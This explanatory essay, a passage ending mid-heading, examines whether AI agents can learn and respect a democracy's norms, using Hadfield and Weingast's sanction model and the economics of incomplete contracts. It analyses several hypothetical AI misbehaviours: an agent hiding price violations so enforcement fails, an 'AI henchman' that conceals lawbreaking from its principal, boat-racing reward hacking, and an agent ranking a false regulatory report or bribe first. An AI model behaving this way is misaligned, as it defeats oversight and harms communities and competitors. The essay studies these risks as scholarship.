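# Whether AI systems can have the normative competence that democracy requires

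## What the question asks and why AI agents raise it

Normative competence, in the broadest sense, is the ability to work out what a community's norms require and to act accordingly. People learn it in childhood and use it all day, mostly without noticing. Researchers in philosophy, law and computer science now ask whether AI systems can have it too. Some argue that a democracy that hands much of its daily business to AI agents will stay healthy only if those agents are normatively competent. In this literature, an AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts over many steps on general instructions, rather than only answering questions.

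Suppose a large retailer buys hundreds of products from thousands of suppliers and lets an AI agent choose the suppliers. The retailer instructs the agent to use the usual criteria of price, quality, and a supplier's record on deliveries and warranties. A local elected official then sends a message urging the retailer to stop buying from a certain supplier, which opposed his re-election. No employee reads every such message, because the retailer bought the agent to save itself that work.

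The criteria of price, quality and delivery do not settle what the agent should do. The supplier meets them as well as it did yesterday, so an agent that followed them alone would carry on buying. Here that is probably the right result. But if the official had written to pass on a court order forbidding payments to the supplier, the same agent would still carry on buying, and it would be wrong to. To disregard the first message and treat the second as binding, the agent needs some understanding of what an official may ask of a private business.

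Adding profit to the criteria makes things worse. Offending an official who can hold up a building permit may cost a company more than replacing a supplier, so an agent that compares the two costs will drop a supplier who opposes the official. If enough purchasing agents do the same, people lose their livelihoods for opposing the official, even though no law forbids it.

The agent could forward the message to a human manager, which is probably the best policy for a single odd email. But it would first have to recognise the email as odd, and the official has good reason to write about "concerns in the community" and not mention the election.

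### Norms, models and written constitutions

A *norm* is a group's shared standard for what behaviour is acceptable. It may be written in a statute or not written down at all. A *sanction* is any response to a violation that leaves the violator worse off, from criticism or a refusal to deal up to a legal penalty. The official's request is wrong because he wants the retailer to impose a heavy penalty, the loss of a contract, on conduct that violates no norm of a democracy.

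Most current agents run on a *language model*, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. In *post-training*, developers turn that program into a usable assistant by showing it good answers and rewarding the kinds of answer they want more of. Other software then gives the model a memory, incoming messages and tools such as an email account or a payment system, and the combination can work as an agent. *Inference time* is when somebody uses the trained model. It matters here because norms can change after training. The purchasing agent receives the official's message at inference time, and the town's customs and court rulings may have changed since the model was trained.

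One post-training technique directly relevant to this question is training on a written *constitution* or *specification*, in which the developer states in ordinary prose the principles that the model should follow. In Anthropic's version, published in 2022 as "constitutional AI", the model drafts an answer, criticises it against one of the principles, and rewrites it. The developer then trains the model on the rewritten answers. Next, the model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits the principles better, and those choices supply the reward for another round of training. People write the principles but do not have to label every answer. OpenAI has also trained models to reason over the text of a specification before they reply.

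The documents have become more ambitious. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar describes Anthropic's early constitution as eclectic and a bit silly, and contrasts it with the much grander "soul document" that replaced it. He suspects that this kind of training is part of why Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, became so useful in late 2025, though better coding skill alone would also explain its success.

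A written constitution does not resolve the purchasing case. It might well contain a sentence against helping officials punish their opponents, but the agent would still have to recognize that a vaguely worded email falls under it. Lazar argues that agents will meet far too many kinds of situation for any list of rules to cover, so every specification will be incomplete and need interpreting. He adds that sending each decision to a human reviewer would throw away the benefit of having agents. He concedes that people could instead keep agents weak or confine them to narrow tasks, as a retailer could do now, but replies that this would forgo a lot of value and become harder as the systems improve. A community that feared the agents enough might still decide to accept those drawbacks.

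### Three kinds of democratic setting

"Functioning in a democratic context" can mean quite different kinds of work. The purchasing agent acts in ordinary commerce and social life, as do agents that hire staff, write advertisements, tutor schoolchildren or answer complaints. These agents serve private principals, and each decision they make is small. Their decisions matter to democracy in combination, because a right to oppose an official is worth little if everyone a person trades with will punish them for using it.

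Other systems help citizens deliberate. One might summarise public comments for a city council, or rank posts on a social media platform so that users see how opinion on a dispute is actually divided. Although such a system doesn't buy anything or give anyone orders, it does harm when it misreports people's views. Those people may never find out that it has done so.

AI agents may also exercise public power, for example by granting or refusing a benefit or deciding whether to charge somebody with a misdemeanour. Claimants who dislike the state's agent have no other state to apply to, unlike a supplier, who can look for another retailer. Lazar expects this use of AI to grow, regrets much of it, and warns that agents "will sometimes be cops, judge, jury and executioner". One of his examples, though, comes from a private company. Some users objected to short-lived restrictions on using Anthropic's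 model Fable 5 for cyber and biological research. A company that uses its model to decide which research people may get help with is in some sense governing them.

If a city used the retailer's purchasing agent with no change to the software, the official's message would become an invitation for a public body to retaliate against a political opponent. The agent would be doing the same task but would have to meet a higher standard of conduct, so evidence that a system copes in commerce is weak evidence that anyone should trust it with public power.

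In all of these settings, the question is whether the system can understand and apply democratic norms. This is separate from whether the public should control how companies develop AI. A laboratory under perfect democratic control might produce an agent that gives in to the official, and a private firm answerable only to its shareholders might produce one that does not.

Whether AI systems should have the rights of citizens is also a separate question, though a related one. Lazar takes a person to be a being that has its own claims against others and can be wronged by them. Shrimp are not persons in this sense, though their interests may count for something. He argues that almost any plausible theory of personhood makes some kind of normative competence a necessary condition, but suggests that personhood might also require something like rational autonomy, the ability to work out what one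 wants from life and pursue it. Competence doesn't entitle humans to a vote either, since a foreign visitor can learn a country's norms and follow them scrupulously without having any say in its elections.

Whether AI systems can acquire normative competence is also a separate question from whether anyone should want them to, because an agent that understands a community's norms very well can help enforce the bad ones as effectively as the good ones.

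### How far agents have already spread

Retail buying has moved partway towards the purchasing case. According to Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants' jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026), retailers had begun by June to use AI to decide what to order and even to make deals. Pactum, which sells a negotiating agent, claims that Walmart has used its bots to extend payment terms across thousands of suppliers. Guitar Center, by contrast, still dealt with its vendors through traditional purchase orders and shipping notices. Walmart says that agentic systems anticipate demand and keep orders moving through its supply chain, and that its tools for merchants automate tasks such as data entry and analysis. Most of these claims come from companies describing their own products, and an agent that negotiates payment terms is not yet deciding alone which supplier to drop.

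The most recent figures for business in general come from EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), a survey published on 3 December. EY, a consultancy, questioned 1,754 senior leaders, 148 of them government officials. Agents make or approve material business decisions in 41% of their organisations, initiate financial transactions in 21%, and sign and execute contracts in 19%. In the past year, 99% of the organisations had at least one problem or near miss that required intervention, but EY did not measure severity and counted mistakes that controls caught in time. The sample is a larger limitation, because EY approached only organisations that already use agents and have annual revenue or a budget of at least $250 million. The answers are also self-reported. The share of all businesses whose agents sign and execute contracts must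 be much lower than 19%.

Other surveys suggest more caution about handing over authority. PYMNTS, a trade publisher, found in November that 89% of large US companies use agentic AI, but only 20% would let agents complete tasks with approval or act independently. Most of the rest would only let them read company directories. *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's annual survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of large organisations are scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%.

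Official statistics are even lower. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts the Census Bureau's figures of 22 October, in which 40.7% of US firms with 250 or more employees reported using AI in any business function. That figure includes all kinds of AI, including chatbots, yet it is less than half of what PYMNTS reports for agents alone. The two populations differ, and the meaning of "agentic" varies, so the percentages are best read as rough orders of magnitude.

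EY's *Autonomous AI is no longer theoretical as adoption grows* (2026) reports on a survey of more than 18,000 consumers in 23 markets. In the previous six months, 16% had used AI that acts without human intervention, and 10% had let an agent buy something for them.

A minority of large organisations therefore have agents with the authority to bind them. It is still a forecast that agents will become so common in daily life that the health of a democracy depends on how they behave, but it is not far-fetched given how quickly adoption is rising at large firms.

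### From machine ethics to democratic norms

People wanted to build machines that behave ethically long before any machine could plausibly do so. By the 2000s, a technical field called machine ethics had formed. Some of its researchers tried to write ethical principles into code, including a formal version of Kant's categorical imperative, in the formulation that forbids treating people merely as means. Others wanted machines to learn from human behaviour, by imitating it, or from human verdicts about trolley cases, which are thought experiments in which a runaway vehicle will kill one group of people or another.

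Lazar mostly thought the field was a waste of time, so he is not a neutral historian of it. But he makes a good point that its systems could not perceive what was morally relevant in a situation. A system can't apply a rule against treating people merely as means unless it notices, among a thousand other details, that one person is using another. In a trolley case, the writer has already picked out the relevant details for the system. When Lazar and three colleagues worked on a small project about AI and moral skill in 2019, the systems of the day performed so badly that even minimal moral competence seemed a hopeless goal.

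Language models made the question practical. Given the official's email and some background on the election, a model can describe the email as apparent political retaliation, although no programmer defined retaliation for it. Lazar dates the change to after mid-2022, with the arrival of ChatGPT and models post-trained to follow instructions. He now thinks the best systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. Much of the recent research focuses on their limitations, and he acknowledges that his own lab has mostly studied whether models can identify the right action. It is a separate question whether they take that action when a contract is at stake and an official is pressuring them.

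The legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield and the computer scientists Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell raise the question for democracy in a March 2026 paper, which is also the source of the purchasing case. Hadfield and her co-authors use "normative competence" to mean the ability to detect sanctions, trace them to the behaviour that caused them, and adjust. Lazar uses it to mean the ability to recognise, understand and act on reasons. In a town where every business does what the official asks and shuns those that refuse, an agent good at reading sanctions may well drop the supplier, while one good at weighing reasons may well keep it.

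## Normative competence as reading what a community punishes

The sense of normative competence that depends on sanctions comes from a theory of law. Hadfield developed it with the political scientist Barry Weingast to explain how law can work without police. Gold Rush California before it had a state government, medieval Iceland and the merchant guilds of medieval Europe all had recognisable legal rules, which ordinary members enforced. *What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2011) presents a mathematical model of how that could happen.

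In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) describe law as one kind of *normative social order*, a stable state in which people's conduct follows the community's shared judgments about behaviour. Custom alone can produce such an order. Under law, an identifiable body, such as a court or a council of elders, states what those judgments are.

Everyone in the model is self-interested, and nobody enjoys obeying rules or feels guilty about breaking them. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell (2026) apply the model to AI agents in *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They do so partly because its assumptions are not specific to humans, and they do not claim that it describes how people actually make decisions.

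### Two buyers and a seller

Two buyers each order goods from the same seller every month and pay in advance. Sometimes the seller can cheat one of them and save the cost of a proper delivery. A cheated buyer has no court to go to and can only refuse to buy the next month.

Suppose the price is 10, a proper delivery costs the seller 6, and the seller values next month's money at 90% of this month's. Cheating saves the seller 6. Losing one order next month costs 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, so a single boycotter cannot deter the seller, but losing both orders costs 7.2, which is enough. With price P, cost c and discount factor δ, the model assumes that δ(P − c) < c < 2δ(P − c), so each buyer needs the other's help to deter cheating.

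The buyers may disagree about what counts as cheating, because each has standards that the other cannot see. A delivery after ten days might be fine for one and useless to the other. They need a *classification institution*, which tells the group which conduct is punishable and makes the answer common knowledge, meaning that everybody knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Hadfield and Weingast's examples include village elders, a merchants' guild and the United States Supreme Court.

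Even with an agreed classification, a buyer who joins a boycott loses a month's trade, perhaps over a wrong done to somebody else. Whether that loss is worthwhile depends on how well the shared rules protect the buyer in future. Say a proper delivery is worth 15 to the buyer, and the seller gets a chance to cheat that buyer one month in five. With no deterrence, the buyer makes an average of 0.8 × 15 − 10 = 2 a month. If the shared rules deter three-quarters of the cheating that this buyer minds, the average rises to 4.25. The buyer therefore gives up 2 during a month's boycott and gains an extra 2.25 every month afterwards.

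The shared rules do not have to match anyone's private standards closely. If the buyers also discount next month's money by 10%, the second buyer to join the boycott gains as long as the rules cover about 7% of the wrongs it cares about. The buyer who starts the boycott has to hold out for two months without knowing whether the other will follow. If it thinks there is a one-half chance that the other will, the rules need to cover about 31% of the wrongs it cares about.

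Once the arrangement is running, either buyer might at some point find that the rules no longer serve it, because private standards drift. If one buyer ignores a clear violation, the other will conclude that it has given up on the rules and will give up too, and the seller will go back to cheating. Each buyer therefore joins the boycott to show that it still supports the rules. The result is an *equilibrium*, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. The seller delivers properly, and boycotts hardly ever happen.

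This explanation works best in very small groups. In a market with a thousand buyers, one buyer's absence would not ruin a boycott, and the others would learn little from it. Hadfield and her co-authors accept that it is an open question why people punish strangers when doing so leaves them worse off. People may have an innate taste for it, the group may punish those who fail to punish, or people may be signalling support, as in the model.

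### Why punishment comes before compliance

Hadfield and Weingast ask why people punish, and how they come to punish the same things, whereas most theories of norms ask why people comply. If a group manages to punish the same things, its self-interested members will comply to avoid punishment. Artificial agents followed the same order in a 2022 simulation by Köster and colleagues, which Hadfield and her co-authors cite. The agents first learned to punish violations, and then learned to avoid the behaviour that others punished.

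The model requires *third-party punishment*, in which someone other than the victim imposes a sanction based on the group's shared classification. A buyer who boycotts only when feeling cheated is retaliating. Retaliation can still be part of a normative order if bystanders tolerate it only when the shared classification supports it. The punishment may be mild, such as mockery, criticism or leaving someone out.

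A state's police and courts also depend on people's willingness to act. Police officers have to make arrests, judges have to rule, and presidents have to obey the rulings. If enough of them refuse, a statute is still law but isn't enforced. Hadfield and Weingast therefore leave official force out of the basic model, though they allow that it can be added.

### What the classifying institution needs

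Hadfield and Weingast derive the qualities of a good classification institution from the problem facing a buyer who has just heard that a seller short-changed someone else. Before giving up a month's trade, the buyer has to predict whether others will see a violation, whether they will act on it, and whether the rules will still be worth supporting next year.

A boycott needs clear rules because it fails if buyers disagree about whether the seller broke them. Unclear rules also make it hard to tell whether a buyer who doesn't join has abandoned the rules or just thinks the seller was in the right. The rules can be complicated as long as somebody can settle what they mean, which is why a legal system usually has a single highest court and why medieval Iceland had an official called the Law Speaker.

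Stability matters more to the buyers than to the seller. The seller only needs the rule to stay the same from the moment it acts until others judge the act. The buyers accept a loss now by boycotting in return for protection over many years, which would be foolish if the rules might change next month.

To be general, the rules have to cover wrongs against everyone whose help is needed, or some of those people will not help. They also have to be abstract enough to handle cases that nobody foresaw. A manufacturer that stops keeping spare stock may suddenly need deliveries on an exact day, and it could not tell from a list of past disputes alone whether a late delivery now counts as a breach.

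If the institution is not neutral, the buyer also has to predict whom the judge likes or owes money to. For the same reason, one buyer can't nominate itself as judge. Hadfield and Weingast add that the process should be open, so that people with unusual circumstances can explain them when a dispute arises.

Legal philosophers such as Lon Fuller had already listed most of these qualities as features of law. Hadfield and Weingast reach a similar list without assuming that anyone values fairness, but their proof covers only part of it. They show that clear, unique and stable classifications are sufficient for order in the two-buyer model. They do not show that these qualities are necessary, and they suspect that a group could live with some ambiguity. They argue informally that neutrality and openness would make the buyers' predictions easier.

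### When such an order is democratic

A group can have all this without being a democracy. Hadfield and Weingast point out that the rules need to protect only those whose participation makes enforcement work. If two rich buyers can deter the seller by themselves, the shared rules need not protect a peasant whom the seller cheats every month. That order would be stable, so we cannot use the model alone to distinguish just norms from unjust ones.

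Hadfield and her co-authors therefore add conditions for a democratic order. The overarching classification institution must reflect values such as the equal worth and dignity of all, it must be open to hearing from the members, and the members must ultimately control it. They draw on the historian of democracy David Stasavage, who describes early societies in which rulers had to seek consent because they lacked the force to rule without it. People who disliked a decision could refuse to cooperate, or leave. Voters in a modern democracy can also replace the people who make the rules.

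This kind of control is worth little if the rules cannot change. Where classification exists only in custom, even respected leaders can find it hard to change. Among the Turkana, a pastoralist people in Kenya, elders can rule on new situations but have little or no power to alter long-standing norms. A legislature, by contrast, can require seat belts or forbid businesses to turn away customers because of their race, and people in time come to expect the new behaviour from one another. Members of a democracy therefore have to keep up with norms that the community may deliberately change.

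### Why a list of norms is not enough

Competence in this sense is the general ability to work out what a community currently punishes and where its norms are heading. It differs from knowing a list of norms much as being able to navigate a city differs from having memorised a route.

Suppose an AI agent sets prices for a chain of shops, and a flood cuts off a town's supply of bottled water. The agent may know that the community disapproves of exploiting a shortage. But it can't tell from that alone whether people will object if it only passes on higher transport costs, or whether anybody still enforces the rule after a month of scarcity. A longer list of norms would have the same gaps as a written constitution, and Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, considers any such static document insufficient.

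Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in *NormGym*. The model completed its task without a violation in 90.7% of episodes when the researchers told it the norm, but in only 44.0% when it had to infer the norm from other agents' behaviour and sanctions.

Hadfield and her co-authors list five capabilities that a competent agent needs. One is detecting sanctions and attributing them to the right action, which they call *feedback detection and attribution*. After the flood, a fall in sales might mean that customers are punishing the shops for their prices, or only that the roads are closed. Simulations often remove this difficulty. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021), for example, assumes that all agents have common knowledge of which events are sanctions.

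*Counterfactual norm reasoning* means forecasting how people would classify and punish an action before the agent takes it. Shops could then predict whether a town would object to higher prices without first charging them. *Normative meta-learning* means learning what sanctioning has in common across communities. An agent that has seen customers object to price rises in one place should need less evidence to predict what people will punish in the next.

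An agent also needs *normative information seeking*, the ability to find out who can settle a doubtful case and ask them. That can be difficult when several bodies claim the right to answer. *Normative Modules* (2024) calls an institution authoritative when no one would gain by using their own classifications while everyone else punishes according to the institution's. The agent has to find out which body the group treats this way, and the trade association's guidance may matter less than the mayor's. Hadfield and her co-authors also propose new digital institutions that an agent could consult directly.

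The last capability, *principal-agent alignment*, concerns the person or firm the agent works for. The agent should be able to warn its principal that a price rise will probably anger the town, and to distinguish a principal who wants to contest the norm openly from an agent that has misunderstood its instructions.

### Blame and blameworthiness

All five of these capabilities would help an agent cheat, because an agent that can predict exactly when people will punish it also knows when it could break a rule unpunished. Hadfield and her co-authors therefore distinguish competence from *normative compliance*, which is keeping to the community's classifications even where a violation would probably go unpunished.

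They turn to Adam Smith, the eighteenth-century economist and moral philosopher, to explain the difference. Smith thought that people judge their own conduct by imagining how an *impartial spectator*, a fair-minded and well-informed observer, would see it. Such an observer may condemn something that no real person has noticed. Smith's moral person wants to avoid being blamed and also being blameworthy, that is, being "the natural and proper object of blame" even if nobody blames them. Someone who finds a wallet on an empty street may know that keeping it is safe and still think it would be wrong.

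In the 2026 paper, Hadfield and her co-authors first use the spectator as a metaphor for competence, the effort of working out how the community would judge an action. In the mathematics, they use it to represent compliance, which fits Smith's distinction better. Their spectator is still more limited than a moral critic, because it knows all the facts but applies the community's own standards. It would catch a shop that hides its overcharging, but it would not object to cheating foreigners if the community approved.

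### The formal version

The mathematics starts from a *Markov game*, a standard model in which several agents act repeatedly and their combined actions determine what situation they face next. A classification C labels every action a in every situation s as permissible (0) or impermissible (1). A sanctioning scheme σ gives the probability of each response an agent might make on seeing a violation, such as complaining, refusing to trade or doing nothing. A joint policy π∗ describes how everyone behaves, including when they punish. C, σ and π∗ form a sanctioning equilibrium if no agent can gain by being the only one to depart from π∗.

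An agent new to a community doesn't know which equilibrium it has entered. Hadfield and her co-authors write θ for a possible normative environment, made up of C, σ and π∗. The agent starts with probabilities over the possible values of θ and revises them as it sees what people do and what they punish. Its reward combines its material payoff with the sanctions it expects. An action can therefore be worth taking for what the agent learns from it, even if it brings no immediate reward.

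Competence compares this agent with one that already knows the environment. Let V(π, θ) be the total reward that the agent's policy π can expect in environment θ, and Vmax(θ) the most that an informed agent could expect there. The agent is *ε-competent* if, averaged over the environments it might meet, it falls short by no more than ε. Reconstructed from the paper's verbal definition, the condition is:

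E[Vmax(θ) − V(π, θ)] ≤ ε

A smaller ε means greater competence, but ε cannot always reach zero. If the only way to discover a rule is to break it and be punished, even a perfect learner will do worse than someone who already knew the rule. Hadfield and her co-authors hypothesize that human communities are similar enough to one another, and their institutions legible enough, for high competence to be possible.

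*Sanction regret* measures failures of compliance. It counts the punishable actions that an agent takes beyond those it would take under π∗, whether or not anyone punishes them, and gives later ones less weight through a discount factor γ. This formula too is a reconstruction from the definition:

SR(π) = E[Σ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ)] under π − E[Σ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ)] under π∗

Since C has only two values, the measure counts every violation equally, so a slightly excessive price adds as much regret as a bribe. A regulator would surely want to weight violations by the harm they do.

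### Raising prices in a shortage

In the flooded town, suppose that raising the price of water gains the shop 4. The agent thinks there is a 0.7 chance that the community forbids this. If it does, 60% of violators suffer a sanction of 10.

Raising the price earns the shop an average of 4 − 0.6 × 10 = −2 where the community forbids the increase, and 4 where the community permits it. An informed agent raises the price only where the community permits it, and earns 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 on average. An uninformed agent that always raises the price earns 0.7 × (−2) + 0.3 × 4 = −0.2 on average, so it does better to leave the price alone and earn 0.

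If the agent can pay 0.5 for a reliable answer about the rule, it earns 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7. That is 0.5 less than the informed agent earns, whereas the cautious agent earns 1.2 less. Asking makes the agent more competent, and would be worth doing at any price below 1.2. The cautious agent complies perfectly but is still not very competent, because it passes up a profit that the community may have allowed.

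Now suppose this agent hides its violations well enough that only 20% of them lead to a sanction. A forbidden price rise then yields 4 − 0.2 × 10 = 2 on average. The agent can expect to make money whether or not the community forbids the increase, so it no longer has any reason to ask.

| Policy | Average earnings, 60% caught | Shortfall from the best policy | Average earnings, 20% caught | Shortfall from the best policy | Expected violations per occasion |
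|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the rule and obeys it | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Never raises the price | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Pays 0.5 to ask, then obeys | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Always raises the price | −0.2 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 0 | 0.7 |

The agent that always raises the price moves from the bottom of the table to the top without learning anything about the town. At a 20% detection rate, it is perfectly competent by the formal definition because no informed agent could earn more, yet it breaks the community's rule seven times out of ten.

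The definitions also don't fully fit this case, because an equilibrium requires that nobody can gain by deviating alone, and this agent gains 2 each time it deviates. The assumed equilibrium therefore fails for this agent, even if it still holds for human shopkeepers, whom the town catches 60% of the time. With these numbers, the threat of punishment deters violations only if the town sanctions more than 40% of them. One can still count the agent's departures from the behaviour the community expects as violations, but that behaviour is no longer in the agent's interest.

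Where the equilibrium holds, self-interest gives a competent agent reason to comply. Compliance matters separately from competence mainly when an agent can escape the sanctions that restrain everyone else. Hadfield and her co-authors worry about this case because AI systems may behave in unexpected ways that defeat existing enforcement.

They suggest that agents should recognise the value to themselves of a stable order. That is a weak motive for the shop's agent, since a single hidden price rise does not endanger the order and each one earns the agent 2. Another possibility is to build compliance in. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) models agents that pursue their own goals while obeying whatever norms they infer from the group's behaviour. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan note that sanctions become important when one cannot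 control other agents' motives. Developers have some control over the motives of the systems they train, so training might produce compliance where the threat of punishment does not. The Hadfield-Weingast model gives no reason to expect such training to succeed or fail, because its agents act only from self-interest.

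## The argument that democracy needs normatively competent agents

Even a developer who could train agents to comply reliably would have to decide what they should comply with. Hadfield and her co-authors argue that nobody can settle this in advance, so agents will have to work much of it out for themselves. They do not number their premises, but their argument amounts to this:

1. AI agents will make a great many everyday decisions that democratic norms govern.
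2. A democracy stays stable only if most such decisions respect those norms.
3. No set of instructions, laws or trained values can fix in advance what the norms require in every case, and the norms change.
4. An agent can therefore respect the norms only if it judges, at inference time, what the community accepts.

If all four are true, a democracy that hands such decisions to AI agents needs those agents to be normatively competent.

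### More messages to the purchasing agent

Hadfield and her co-authors give the retailer's purchasing agent several awkward messages besides the official's. In one, a supplier has won a small-claims judgment against the retailer over unpaid bills and wants the money before it delivers the current order. The retailer legally owes this money, but by the agent's usual criteria the supplier only has worse payment terms than its rivals, so the agent might switch to one of them. The agent could probably ignore the judgment without consequences if the supplier depends on the retailer's business, but would have to pay if the retailer depends on the supplier. Respect for courts would require payment in either case, though it's less clear how soon.

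In another case, many people on social media accuse a retailer's long-standing supplier of not paying its taxes. In a second version, a lower court has found the supplier guilty, and in a third, the supplier has only expressed political support for people who refuse to pay. Many people would treat the conviction as a reason to stop buying, unless an appeal is pending, and would think the political opinion is none of the retailer's business. The accusation is harder to judge because it might be true.

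A third supplier has been delivering late and offers the agent something in return for a new contract. A lower price would be ordinary bargaining. But the supplier might offer to falsely tell a regulator that the retailer's competitor sells unsafe products, or to send money to the agent's own crypto wallet. An agent that ranks offers by value to the retailer could easily put the false report first, since damaging a competitor may be worth more than a discount.

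### Will agents have that much discretion?

The forecast in premise 1 is based on developers' ambitions. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed in 2023 testing whether AI systems could turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. Hadfield and her co-authors write that, to pass, an agent would have to design a product, sign contracts with a manufacturer and a warehouse, set prices, write advertisements, deal with regulators and complaints, and perhaps hire people. Laws and norms about discrimination, honesty, privacy and safety apply at nearly every step.

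But agents may never get this much freedom. Most of the large US companies in the PYMNTS survey were still unwilling to let agents complete tasks. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) worry about lawless agents, but they too describe the agents of the time as brittle and unreliable. Their proposals concern future systems that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer.

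The computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni predicted that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone found a credible way to make them safe. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) concludes that this prediction has not come true. This is evidence that people will adopt agents before they are proven safe, but not that people will give them wide discretion.

A better reply is that narrow agents face the same problem, since all the cases above arise in choosing suppliers, which is a narrow job. Close supervision would help more than limiting agents to narrow jobs, but it has drawbacks.

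If premise 1 is only partly true, the argument shows only that any organisation that lets an agent decide such matters unsupervised needs the agent to be competent, even if few organisations do so. That is a reason for a retailer to be concerned, but a much weaker reason to think that the health of a whole democracy is at stake.

### Could liability do the job?

Premise 2 draws on the economist Kaushik Basu, who wrote that "the state is nothing but a set of beliefs". Even police and courts depend on voluntary cooperation, and each official cooperates partly because they expect the others to.

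Hadfield and her co-authors extend the point to private business. Suppose a government tells employers to dismiss workers who oppose decrees that no legislature has passed. Courts might intervene, but lawsuits are slow, expensive and uncertain. A lot therefore depends on whether employers refuse, and on whether they expect other employers to approve of their refusal. If AI agents handle staffing, it will be the agents that refuse or comply.

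The premise covers only "most" decisions because democracies survive a lot of tax evasion and many timid employers, though nobody knows how much they can withstand. If many AI agents run on the same model, they could do more damage than the same number of careless people, because they would tend to make the same mistake at the same time.

One could accept all this and still deny that the agents themselves need any normative competence. Under the doctrine of *respondeat superior*, employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit at work, and courts could similarly hold the retailer responsible for its purchasing agent's conduct. To avoid lawsuits, the retailer would choose well-behaved agents, watch them closely, or do without them. Democratic order would still depend on people and firms, which the law can already deter.

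O'Keefe and colleagues support liability but consider it a weak safeguard in some settings. They describe an *AI henchman*, an agent that is loyal to its principal and obeys the law only when that serves the principal's interests, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit. A henchman would commit only wrongs that are hard to trace. It would not betray its principal for a plea bargain, and its memory might be erasable. It could also hide its lawbreaking from the principal, who could then plausibly deny knowing about it. In the case of the false report, nobody at the retailer would have to know about the deal.

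Existing law also has gaps. Under respondeat superior, an employer is liable only if the employee has committed a tort, meaning a civil wrong, so a court would first have to be able to treat the software's behaviour as a tort. Officials and the state often have immunity, which makes liability weakest where agents exercise public power. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) points out that autonomous agents are not yet subjects of legal systems. She argues that courts and regulators depend on registration, and proposes registering and identifying agents as states already do with companies and cars. A register should make it easier to find the firm behind an agent, so the liability objection could become stronger with time.

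The principal's liability has never been the only safeguard against misconduct by human agents either. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), an independent analysis of O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal, quotes their observation that the law of agency assumes agents have their own duty to obey the law. A human purchasing manager, for example, can go to prison for filing a false report.

The largest gap is that many breaches of democratic norms are legal. In most circumstances, a retailer can stop buying from a supplier for any reason. If its agent stops buying to please an official, the supplier probably has no claim against the retailer.

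If liability can handle serious unlawful harm, premise 2 narrows to the claim that democracy depends on agents respecting norms that courts do not enforce. Those norms still include much of what makes it safe to oppose people in power. Where liability does work, it works partly by giving firms like the retailer a reason to pay for an agent that can recognise a court order or a bribe.

### Why instructions leave gaps

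The case for premise 3 comes from the economics of contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare instructing an AI system with hiring a person. Ideally, an employer would write a *complete contingent contract*, an enforceable agreement that fixes the worker's reward for every action in every possible state of the world, but nobody can do this in practice. Even a contract that looks complete, such as one to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, omits some conditions. The parties did not intend the seller to deliver after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or the buyer to pay for rotten peas.

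Such gaps arise partly because people can't foresee everything, and writing down what they do foresee takes time and money. There are also facts a court can't verify, so a clause about them would be useless. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect a judge to know more later than they know now.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the *reward function*, the rule that scores an AI system's behaviour in training, has gaps for similar reasons. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, expecting it to try to win. The system instead learned to score highly by going round in circles and hitting the same targets, and never finished the race.

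*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models. A complete contract would need to specify the right reward r(x, y) for every possible input x and output y, and there are far too many pairs to go through. If only twenty yes-or-no facts mattered to a decision about dropping a supplier, they could combine in 2²⁰ ways, more than a million. A general rule covers many combinations at once, but somebody has to decide whether it fits the case.

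Rewarding only what is easy to measure can make an agent worse at everything else. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that if a school pays teachers by their students' test scores, the teachers will spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary may be better. Similarly, a purchasing agent with a strong reward for low prices will tend to sacrifice whatever the reward leaves out, including respect for court judgments. The retailer could reduce this pressure by weakening the reward, but the agent would still not know what to do about the judgment.

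People manage with incomplete contracts because their community fills in the gaps. Suppose a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and then someone puts a vase in its path. If its reward counts only boxes, it will knock the vase over. A human mover with an equally simple contract will walk around the vase. Her contract has *implied terms*, which come from law and custom, and she knows that if she breaks the vase, she may have to pay for it or lose her reputation.

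Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think it is as impossible for developers to add the implied terms as it is to write a complete contract, because the terms depend so much on context. If the boxes contain equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody will care about a broken vase. But if the vase is sacred, and the patients believe that breaking it would anger the gods and hinder their recovery, they may care a great deal.

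The laws and customs that fill the gaps in a contract have gaps too. A norm against trading with tax evaders does not settle whether one conviction by a lower court is enough to count someone as a tax evader. Norms also change, so mentioning "diversity, equity and inclusion" in a company's advertising may go from expected to contentious within a few years.

None of this shows how big the remaining gaps are. Human employees also work from incomplete instructions, usually without incident. Two proposals are meant to make the gaps small enough to tolerate.

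### Agents that follow the law

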